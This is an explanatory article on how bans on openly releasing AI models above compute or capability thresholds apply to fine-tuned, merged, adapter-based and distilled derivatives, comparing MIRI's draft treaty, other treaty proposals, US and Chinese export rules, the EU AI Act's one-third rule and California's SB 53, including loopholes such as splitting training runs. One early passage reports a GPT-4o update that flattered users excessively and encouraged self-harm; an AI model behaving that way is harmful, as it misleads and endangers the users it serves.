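# Fine-tuned, merged and distilled AI models under a ban on open release above a threshold

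## Release thresholds and the ways a published model can be changed

A release threshold is a legal limit on the AI models that a developer may publish for anyone to download. The rule forbids or places conditions on publishing models that exceed a set amount of training compute or a set level of ability. Developers may freely publish models below the threshold, but other people often train those models further, combine them with one another, or use their outputs to train new models. A model that was below the threshold when it was released may therefore lead to models that are above it. Whether a rule covers these derived models, and who is responsible for them, depends on definitions that are easy to leave vague.

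### Weights, training compute and open release

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and training sets them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training adds further rounds on narrower data, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and alter it.

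Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car travels, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers commonly publish models.

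Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download them. It falls short of "open source" in the software sense because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. It still gives users much more access than the usual commercial arrangement, in which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Some companies also let customers train a hosted model on their own data without giving them the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, rates this intermediate option as less risky than open release because the provider can still monitor use and revoke access.

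Nobody can revoke an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran only on the company's own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which had more than three million downloads a month.

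A hosting platform can delete its copy of a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or reposted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Licence terms do not solve these problems either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence.

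This makes publication the decisive moment for rule-makers. Once a model is released, its developer no longer controls every copy, even if the model turns out to help people make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes how people benefit from having a model's files. Researchers can study its inner workings, which some safety research requires. Small firms can build on a model they could never afford to train, which weakens the hold of the largest companies. Organisations can run the model on their own premises and keep sensitive data there.

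The question became a public dispute in July 2026. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reported that 235 companies backed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open models. Anthropic, the most prominent company not on the list, said it was not seeking a ban on open weights as a category. It asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

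### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold measures what went into a model. A capability threshold measures what the model can do.

Compute is by far the easier threshold to administer. A developer can estimate it before training, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. A high limit also spares universities and small firms, because only expensive training runs reach it. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the institute's draft treaty, which uses a compute threshold and is meant to prevent the premature creation of AI far beyond human ability.

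Compute is only a rough measure of danger, though. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats it as a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, for several reasons. More compute reduces a model's errors fairly smoothly, but particular abilities can arrive in jumps. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at around 2×10²² FLOP. Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed threshold, because developers need less and less compute to reach the same ability. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also includes later training.

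A capability threshold directly targets the harm people fear, but applying it requires judgment. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential legislative proposal from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the company wanted the government to block models only where they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Chip usage logs can't show whether a model meets that threshold, so someone has to test the model and debate what the results imply.

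Tse and colleagues argue that tests of an open model should measure the abilities a well-resourced outsider could extract by training it further, and that the model as published is a poor guide to these. Thinking Machines took this approach before releasing its Inkling models. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them for chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking skills. The altered versions did no better than open models already in circulation, and the company released the models.

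A derivative, meaning a model made from an earlier one, can exceed a capability threshold but not a compute threshold, or the reverse. A short round of training that brings out a dangerous skill adds little to the FLOP total. A very long round that teaches a model the land law of a small country could push it over a compute limit without making it more dangerous.

### How other people change a published model

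Anyone can fine-tune a base model by taking its published weights, training them further on new data and saving the altered weights as their own model. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than the original training, though a rich company could spend much more.

An adapter is a small file of added weights that changes how a base model behaves. Its maker doesn't change the base model's own weights and can publish the adapter by itself, but users must load it on top of their own copy of the base model to use it.

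Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, often with no training. The merged model may have skills from each parent, even though making it took almost no compute.

Distillation transfers ability from a strong model, the teacher, to another model, the student. A developer collects the teacher's outputs and trains the student to imitate them. This requires access only to the outputs, so the teacher's weights need not be public.

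These methods require very different levels of skill. Tse and colleagues estimate that a competent developer with one machine and free tools can make an adapter or do modest fine-tuning, while retraining all of a model's weights takes a professional team. The need for a professional team offers only limited protection, because the team can repost the retrained model for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues observe that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable when harm follows.

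### A case with three parties

Suppose that a country forbids the open release of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developer A trains a model with 5×10²⁴ FLOP and lawfully publishes the weights. B, an unrelated company, downloads them, trains the model for another 6×10²⁴ FLOP and uploads the result to C, a hosting platform, where anyone can download it. The uploaded model has been trained with a total of 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, but A and B each performed fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and C performed none. Which act broke the rule?

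That depends first on what the law means by a model. If the law treats B's upload as a new model and counts only the training B did, its training compute is 6×10²⁴ FLOP and the upload is lawful. If the law counts cumulative compute, meaning a model's own compute plus that of the models it came from, the upload exceeds the limit by a tenth. A drafter could also treat the upload as a version of A's model, and a court would then have to decide whether A's lawful release covers B's version too.

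If B trains an adapter and uploads only that, the file on C's servers is small and does nothing alone. Each user creates the forbidden combination on their own computer by loading the adapter onto A's weights, and a definition written for complete models would probably not cover this. Replacing the compute limit with a capability limit removes the need to add up training compute, but somebody still has to decide whether to test the adapter alone or the model a user can assemble with it.

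The meaning of "release" is just as unclear. A published weights, B uploaded weights, and C continues to offer them; in ordinary speech, all three make a model available. If the law treats continued availability as a new release, lowering the threshold later could make both A's original file and C's hosting of it unlawful. The NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 US government report, covers options that each regulate a different act, including prohibitions on wide distribution, export controls, and limits on access through a web interface.

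B might keep the weights and sell access through a website. B would then have released nothing under a rule about publishing weights, but governments do not always read such terms narrowly. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, although customers could use those models only through hosted access. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

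A rule can also apply before anyone releases a model. *Article IV* of MIRI's draft, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, so A and B would both have been in breach while their weights were still private.

The law must also assign the duty to someone. B is the natural candidate, because B did the training that crossed the threshold and then chose to publish. But B can calculate the total compute only if A has disclosed how much the base model took, and B may be anonymous or abroad. A is probably easier to find, but A obeyed the law, may never have heard of B and can't withdraw the weights. C can delete the file within minutes of learning that the model is over the threshold. However, the weights don't record how many operations produced them, so C must rely on B's word or on some record of the model's lineage, the chain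 of earlier models from which it came.

The case gets harder if ten strangers split B's work, each adding 6×10²³ FLOP of training to the file the previous one uploaded. On a cumulative count, the ninth crosses the limit with a training run equal to 6 per cent of it, and may not know that the other eight exist.

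## What draft treaties and export rules say about models changed after release

### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit on further training of existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary on each article. MIRI repeated the limits unchanged in its May 2026 summary. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement from day to day.

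Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, such as its weights, through gradient-based methods or other kinds of search and learning. Its examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that downloads an open model and trains it further is conducting a training run. A merge may involve no optimisation, so it is unclear whether the definition covers merging. Post-training means any training run that follows a model's pre-training, and it includes all training of models that existed before the treaty took effect.

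Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and requires permission for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. The state must report them in advance, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve them in writing at the training facility, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without telling the Technical Body. Under the version of Article IV on the If Anyone Builds It website, the developer may go ahead if the treaty's agency does not reply within 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time.

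The lower limit on post-training is a response to open release. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and that the weights of many would be public by the time a treaty took effect. They conclude that governments cannot stop people from using those weights but can prevent large modifications to them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a single run at the post-training limit would add 2 per cent, which is still a great deal of fine-tuning. They also warn that a new method which made much better use of fine-tuning compute would be a major risk to the agreement, and this is one reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

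The commentary explains the limit as a rule for models that predate the treaty, but the definition of post-training covers every run that follows a model's pre-training, whenever that took place. Suppose a start-up trains a new model with 2×10²³ FLOP after the treaty takes effect, and a year later wants to use another 2×10²³ FLOP to train it on fresh text. The second run would count as post-training at twice the limit. Yet with the inspectors' approval, the start-up could train a replacement from scratch with 9×10²³ FLOP. The definitions can also be too lenient. A developer could lawfully pre-train a model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP and then post-train it with just under 10²³, for a total almost 10 per cent above the strict limit.

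The draft treaty limits training, and none of its fifteen articles restricts the publication of weights. Article I forbids the deployment of superintelligence, but the draft defines that as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is far beyond the models discussed here. Article VIII forbids publishing banned research, such as work on more efficient training methods. It doesn't mention models, though someone might argue that releasing a model shares the research behind it. A developer whose training run the inspectors approved could post the weights online the same day. The draft doesn't limit the grounds for refusing approval, so an inspector might refuse because the developer planned to publish, but wouldn't have to.

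The draft also has no rule for the weights from an illegal training run. A member state that discovers such a run must report it, and must halt it if it is still going. If the run has finished, Article IV doesn't require anyone to delete the weights, and people who download them commit no breach. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, could impose further restrictions on a member state that had violated the treaty, which might include an order to take the weights down.

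### A large modification made in small runs

The limits in Article IV apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding runs together. Ten post-training runs of 9×10²² FLOP on the same open model would each stay within the limit but total 9×10²³ FLOP, nine times the limit for a single run. On gpt-oss-120b, the ten runs would add 18 per cent to the model's training compute.

The authorities would know about these runs. Each is above 10²² FLOP, so the state must report it and both inspectors must approve it. They would presumably notice if the same model were submitted for a sixth or seventh time. If monitoring found worrying abilities, the Technical Body could pause the whole series, because its power to halt training covers classes of runs. All this depends on the inspectors' judgment, however, and a developer who met every written condition would have reason to complain if they refused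 approval.

Smaller runs don't need the inspectors' approval. A hundred runs of 9×10²¹ FLOP also add up to 9×10²³ FLOP. The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. By its figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish each run in 15 minutes and all hundred in about 25 hours. Inspectors monitor chip use at any facility of that size, so they could observe the runs, but they would then have to show which provision the runs broke.

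A hundred consecutive runs by one company could arguably be counted together. The commentary describes the thresholds in terms of the total operations used to train an AI, which suggests a cumulative count, and the runs might well be a single "computational process". The company's lawyer would point to Article V, which expressly forbids owners to split up a cluster of chips to escape monitoring. Article IV has no matching clause about splitting up a run, so the lawyer could say that the drafters left it out deliberately. Article VIII does restrict research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but that would hardly cover saving a file and starting again.

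Other compute thresholds can have the same weakness as the one in MIRI's draft. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine legal loopholes in such thresholds, including fine-tuning, distillation and the expansion of existing models. The EU and California have written rules for counting later training, and the Technical Body could do the same by revising the treaty's definitions, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses to produce its final system. Under that principle, the company's hundred runs would count together. The principle is less helpful when ten strangers each train the file that the last one uploaded, because they have no common project and perhaps none of them is trying to evade the rules.

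Someone could also break the post-training limit outright on unmonitored chips. Article V requires monitoring only for clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, on assumptions they call realistic but optimistic, and two years to perform 10²⁴. The same chips would therefore reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

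According to the commentary, two years is long enough to make illegal training somewhat impractical. That is reasonable for someone training a new model, but someone modifying an open model reaches the prohibited level in a tenth of the time. The modification run would be illegal from its first day, because any run above 10²² FLOP needs advance approval even on an unmonitored cluster, but the authorities would have to learn of it from a whistleblower, a chip seller or an intelligence service.

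### Treaties that regulate systems or their development

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed other draft treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate development above a compute threshold, with proposed levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023, would have member states prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a threshold, as well as their development. The threshold would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, and systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but subject to safety regulation.

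A ban this broad covers everyone who handles a forbidden derivative. The publisher transfers the model, people who download it possess it, and a hosting platform does both. The ban also covers the final model, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the training into small runs, as long as all the runs count toward the threshold.

The treaty doesn't define fine-tuning or derivatives, and it bases its thresholds on "the compute required to develop" a system. Whether a derivative's total includes the compute used to train its base model depends on the meaning of that phrase. Nobody could have made the derivative without the base model, which suggests counting the compute for both. But "required" could also mean the least compute that would suffice, which falls as training methods improve and which no inspector could determine from records of chip use.

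If compute is counted cumulatively, even a trivial fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B would produce another forbidden system. Llama itself would already be illegal, at almost 40 times the threshold, because the treaty has no exception for models published before it took effect. Member states would have to outlaw files that their citizens had downloaded lawfully. The same problem would recur whenever they lowered the threshold, which they would review at least once a year. MIRI's draft avoids this by accepting that the old weights will stay in use. Miotti and Wasil's treaty also requires emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but its example is withdrawing access through an API (the interface through which customers' software reaches a model on the developer's servers), which would not affect weights people already have.

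Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and governance. If a government's AI safety institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause the model's development. The institutes would also set the threshold and decide how to calculate it, including whether to count post-training compute, which experts disagree about.

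The institutes would therefore decide how derivatives are treated. If they counted only pre-training, no amount of fine-tuning could bring a model under the treaty. If they counted everything from the base model onwards, a student who fine-tuned a large open model for an afternoon would have a model above the threshold and might need a full set of audits. A sensible institute would presumably exempt small additions, but the treaty gives no guidance on what counts as small.

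The proposal has no provision on publishing weights either. An institute could consider the effects of publication during an audit, since it must assess the risk of malicious use. The review justifies strict information security partly on the grounds that attackers who steal a model's weights could remove its safety filters and fine-tune it. Publishing the weights lets anyone do the same, so the lack of a rule on publication is odd.

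According to Scholefield and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, favours training compute over the number of parameters as the measure for a threshold because compute is easier to monitor. Compute is also the better measure for derivatives. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but not how many there are, so a threshold based only on their number would miss it. The campaign group PauseAI includes both training compute and the number of parameters in its proposed threshold.

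### Export controls and published weights

Export law has long covered goods made abroad with controlled parts or tools. In January 2025 the US government extended this approach to model weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the rule and gave exporters 120 days before most of its requirements applied. The government has since rescinded the rule, but it is still a useful template because it dealt directly with both further training and publication.

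The US Department of Commerce's interim final rule controlled the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The law firm Faegre Drinker's guide, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, explains that this count included any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating data. A model trained with 6×10²⁵ operations and then trained with another 6×10²⁵ would therefore have exceeded the threshold, at 1.2×10²⁶, even though neither round of training reached it alone. MIRI's draft has no comparable way of adding up a model's training.

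Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule applied to closed models and exempted weights that were freely available to the public. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer abroad, but the rule no longer applied once anyone could download them. This is the reverse of a release threshold, which restricts publication. An export control of this kind is meant to keep weights secret, so it has no purpose after they are published.

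The threshold could also rise. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a further exemption for any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If someone had published a derivative trained with a total of 3×10²⁶ operations, closed models below that level would presumably have become free to export too. That makes sense if the aim is to keep an advantage over foreign competitors, who could download the published model anyway. The same exemption would defeat a ban on open release, because publishing one model illegally would make it legal to publish any model trained with fewer operations.

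Under the rule, whether US law covered foreign-made model weights depended on the hardware used to produce them. According to the test quoted in a National Law Review article, the weights were covered if they were the product of a plant, or a major component of a plant, that was itself subject to US export law and on a list of controlled equipment, which included advanced AI chips. The origin of the base model did not matter. An entirely foreign model trained by a foreign company on controlled American chips could have met the test, but an American model trained further on chips outside US jurisdiction would not have.

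China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are organised by type of technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the government proposed adding 14 technologies to its list of prohibited exports and 26 to its list of restricted ones, and that 23 of the 40 concern AI. One proposal would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. The revision is part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

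According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export rules cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers' access through an API. They exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

The exemption would probably not cover everything made from a published model. If a Chinese company fine-tunes an open Chinese model on sensitive government data, the original weights remain exempt because they are already public. What the company added is new, so the prohibition could apply to the derivative even if the fine-tuning took very little compute. If the company had added less sensitive restricted technology, it could presumably apply for a simplified licence and then publish. The Chinese draft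 could thus allow the government to review a derivative before its open release, unlike the American rule.

### A model modified outside the treaty

Suppose MIRI's treaty is in force, and a developer in a member state trains a new model with 8×10²³ FLOP. The inspectors approve, and the developer publishes the weights. A company in a state that never joined the treaty downloads them, trains the model for another 5×10²³ FLOP, and uploads the result to a hosting platform in a member state, where people all over the world download it. The derivative took 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP in total to train, which is above the strict limit, and the company's own run was five times the limit on post-training.

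The original developer has complied with the treaty, and the company's government never accepted it. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent this situation earlier, by keeping AI chips out of non-member states. Member states would start from a presumption against selling chips to them. The company could rent chips in a member state, since the draft permits remote access, but the inspectors there should block the training run. If the company had acquired its own H100s, the training would take a year with 16 of them or about two months with 100.

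Member states can act while the training is still under way. Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and Article XII allows member states to act against such attempts anywhere. They would normally start with sanctions and similar pressure, and could use sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate. It seems very unlikely that a government would bomb a data centre to stop someone fine-tuning a public model of modest size.

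Once the company has uploaded the weights, force would achieve little. Article XII requires member states to end their action when the dangerous activity stops, and the training has already stopped. The weights are now on a server in a member state, where the treaty doesn't forbid anyone from hosting, downloading or running them. A user there could also train the model for almost another 10²² FLOP without asking permission.

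Miotti and Wasil's treaty would cover the file. Member states must prohibit possession and use of models above the threshold, so if the base model's training compute is added to the company's, every download within their borders is illegal, wherever the company is. This ban has an advantage over a rule about training because it doesn't depend on the non-member state's cooperation. But the company might not disclose which base model it used or how long it trained, and if the authorities counted only the company's own 5×10²³ FLOP, the derivative would be below the threshold. The ban would also make offenders of thousands of users who didn't know how much compute went into the file.

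The duties in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty apply to development, and here the development happened in a state outside the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that might help. An international organisation would certify states that met its safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The review compares this to the EU AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market. Such a rule could act as an import ban on the derivative, although a free download involves no sale and does not go through customs. Enforcement would probably fall on the hosting platform.

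The export rules would restrict this model less. Even with a threshold low enough to cover it, the AI Diffusion Rule would not have controlled the weights after the company published them, whatever chips the company had used. If the original developer were Chinese, China's draft would exempt the base model as technology already public, and the company's changes would not be exports from China because it made them elsewhere.

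## Further training and the counting of compute

Applying a compute limit to a derivative requires calculating how much compute went into the model. The arithmetic is simple, but rule-makers disagree about which compute to count.

### How further training adds compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model predicts each token in turn, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

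C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the worked example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took about 7.5×10²² FLOP to train.

The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should be the number of active parameters. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. A regulator who used the total would overstate the model's compute more than thirtyfold.

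The formula also works for further training. Continued pre-training continues the original kind of training on new text, often a very large amount of it. A trillion extra tokens would add about 1.9×10²³ FLOP to Kimi K2.5's training compute. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of carefully chosen examples would add one ten-thousandth as much.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model generates its own training material by making many attempts at each task. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on only a tenth of the generated tokens, each training token accounts for about twenty operations per active parameter in generation and six in training. Counting only the six would then miss most of the compute.

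The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. An inspector with chip logs would probably use this method. Either kind of estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer who reports 9×10²⁴ FLOP may have used between 6.3×10²⁴ and 1.17×10²⁵.

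### Three ways to count

Suppose that one company publishes a model trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP, and another company trains it further with 2.5×10²⁴.

A rule that counts each run alone, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would put the second company's figure at 2.5×10²⁴. The company would need no information about the base model, but it could split its training into smaller runs.

The cumulative total is 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP. This total describes the finished model better, and splitting up the training doesn't change it. However, calculating it requires knowing the base model's history.

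The ratio of added to original compute is 31 per cent. This ratio measures how much the second company changed the model, which helps to decide whether that company should be responsible for it. It doesn't show whether the model is large, since a student who doubles the training compute of a tiny model has a ratio of 100 per cent.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU uses the cumulative total to classify a model and the ratio to decide who is responsible for it. The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model rather than banning open release. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its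 training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whether the provider offers the model for download or through an API.

In the Commission's view, a provider that keeps training its own model is still working on the same model and must keep track of the total compute. Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, others who modify the model become providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether they used more than one third of the original model's training compute. In the example above, a third would be about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, so the second company is just under the threshold.

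The Commission uses a ratio because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would apply to smaller changes in large models than in small ones. It set the ratio at one third, expecting a model modified to that extent to show a significant change, but it cites no measurements. In July 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications might meet the criterion at that time and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

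A modifier may not know how much compute the base model took, and may have no way to estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a fixed figure:

- If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider above one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴.
- For any other base model, the limit is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²².

The substitute is normally stricter than the real ratio. If the base model took 8×10²⁴ FLOP to train but the modifier can't find that out, adding 0.4 per cent more compute is enough to make the modifier a provider. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to look for the true figure, and original developers help them by publishing it.

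A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. They must document the changes, and their copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data they added. If they publish the derivative under a free and open-source licence and it has no systemic risk, they don't need the technical documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third threshold as high and says most fine-tuning will not reach it.

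Limiting duties to the modifier's own contribution makes less sense for systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model that already has systemic risk and crosses the one-third line must notify the Commission and meet the extra safety obligations, because the original provider could not have foreseen so large a change. They can document their own data separately, but they have to test the whole model for dangerous abilities, because their contribution can't be tested on its own.

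Responsibility for a modification below the one-third threshold is unclear. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider probably stays responsible for changes it didn't make, although the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider about them. Orrick suggests that providers secure reporting and audit rights by contract. That is practical for a commercial licence, but not for an open model that strangers can download without negotiating terms.

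At the start of May 2026, the European Commission's page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 text. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply. The guidelines themselves aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

### A base model carried over 10²⁵ FLOP

The guidelines' section on systemic risk covers only modifiers whose base model is already classified as having systemic risk. For a smaller base, the annex on counting compute applies. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the total must include the compute used to train those weights. In the three-party case, company B added 6×10²⁴ FLOP to a base that had taken 5×10²⁴. The total is 1.1×10²⁵, so the Act presumes systemic risk. Because B added 120 per cent of the original compute, B is the provider and has the duty to notify.

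The two tests don't always fit together so well. Anyone who takes a base model of 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP or less over the 10²⁵ line has to add more than a third of the base's compute, and so becomes a provider. A base between 7.5×10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP can cross the line with a smaller addition. The company that added 2.5×10²⁴ to a base of 8×10²⁴ produced a model above the line, but it isn't the provider under the one-third indicator. The original developer only put a model below the line on the market.

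The Commission could deal with this by deciding that taking a model over the threshold is a significant change in itself, since one third is only an indicator. It can also designate an individual model as having systemic risk. A ban on open release would need a firmer rule, because the publisher has to know before uploading a model whether doing so is legal.

The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a developer must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data it later discarded. For a model without systemic risk, the developer counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. A company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning might therefore exceed 10²⁵ FLOP on the broad definition while staying below the one-third threshold on the narrow one. Neither total includes safety testing,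 failed experiments or the training of separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning.

### SB 53's cumulative count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Like the EU's threshold, California's triggers transparency and safety duties but doesn't forbid publication.

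The clause plainly covers a company that keeps training its own model. The clause is less clear when the base model belongs to someone else. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 7×10²⁵ operations and adds 4×10²⁵. The total is 1.1×10²⁶, which is over the threshold. But the act's duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so the company could argue that it used only 4×10²⁵. The state could reply that the definition refers back to the cumulative count, which includes the original run regardless of who carried it out. A drafter could avoid this dispute by adding the words "by any person".

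### The proposal to ignore additions below 15 per cent

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower ratio than the EU's: a regulator would add fine-tuning to a model's total compute only if it used more than 15 per cent of the original compute. The same rule would apply whether the developer did the fine-tuning all at once or in instalments. They designed it for President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but didn't mention fine-tuning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the rule would work with any cumulative threshold.

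They ignore small additions because no regulator could follow every modified model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, and the Hugging Face website already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. At the 10²⁶ threshold, by contrast, 15 per cent of the training compute would cost about $15 million, which only a large organisation could afford.

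The figure of 15 per cent comes from research on pre-training. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text with a number called the loss, which falls as training compute increases. Pistillo and Villalobos take the relationship from a 2022 DeepMind paper about a model called Chinchilla, and assume that loss is proportional to C^(−0.15). They put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1 per cent, so a fall of 2 per cent is large enough to be confident that the model has improved. The compute needed for that fall is:

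0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer would have to increase compute by 14.4 per cent, which is rounded up to 15. By the same formula, a one-third increase in compute, the EU's figure, would reduce the loss by about 4 per cent.

The calculation applies the exponent of about 0.15 to the total loss, but in the formula that DeepMind fitted, the exponent describes only the part of the loss that training can reduce. The rest is a constant, 1.69. The formula puts Chinchilla's total loss at about 1.94, so a 2 per cent fall in the total is a much larger share of the reducible part, and achieving it would take about three times the compute. If the aim is to find the smallest detectable improvement in total loss, 15 per cent is far too low.

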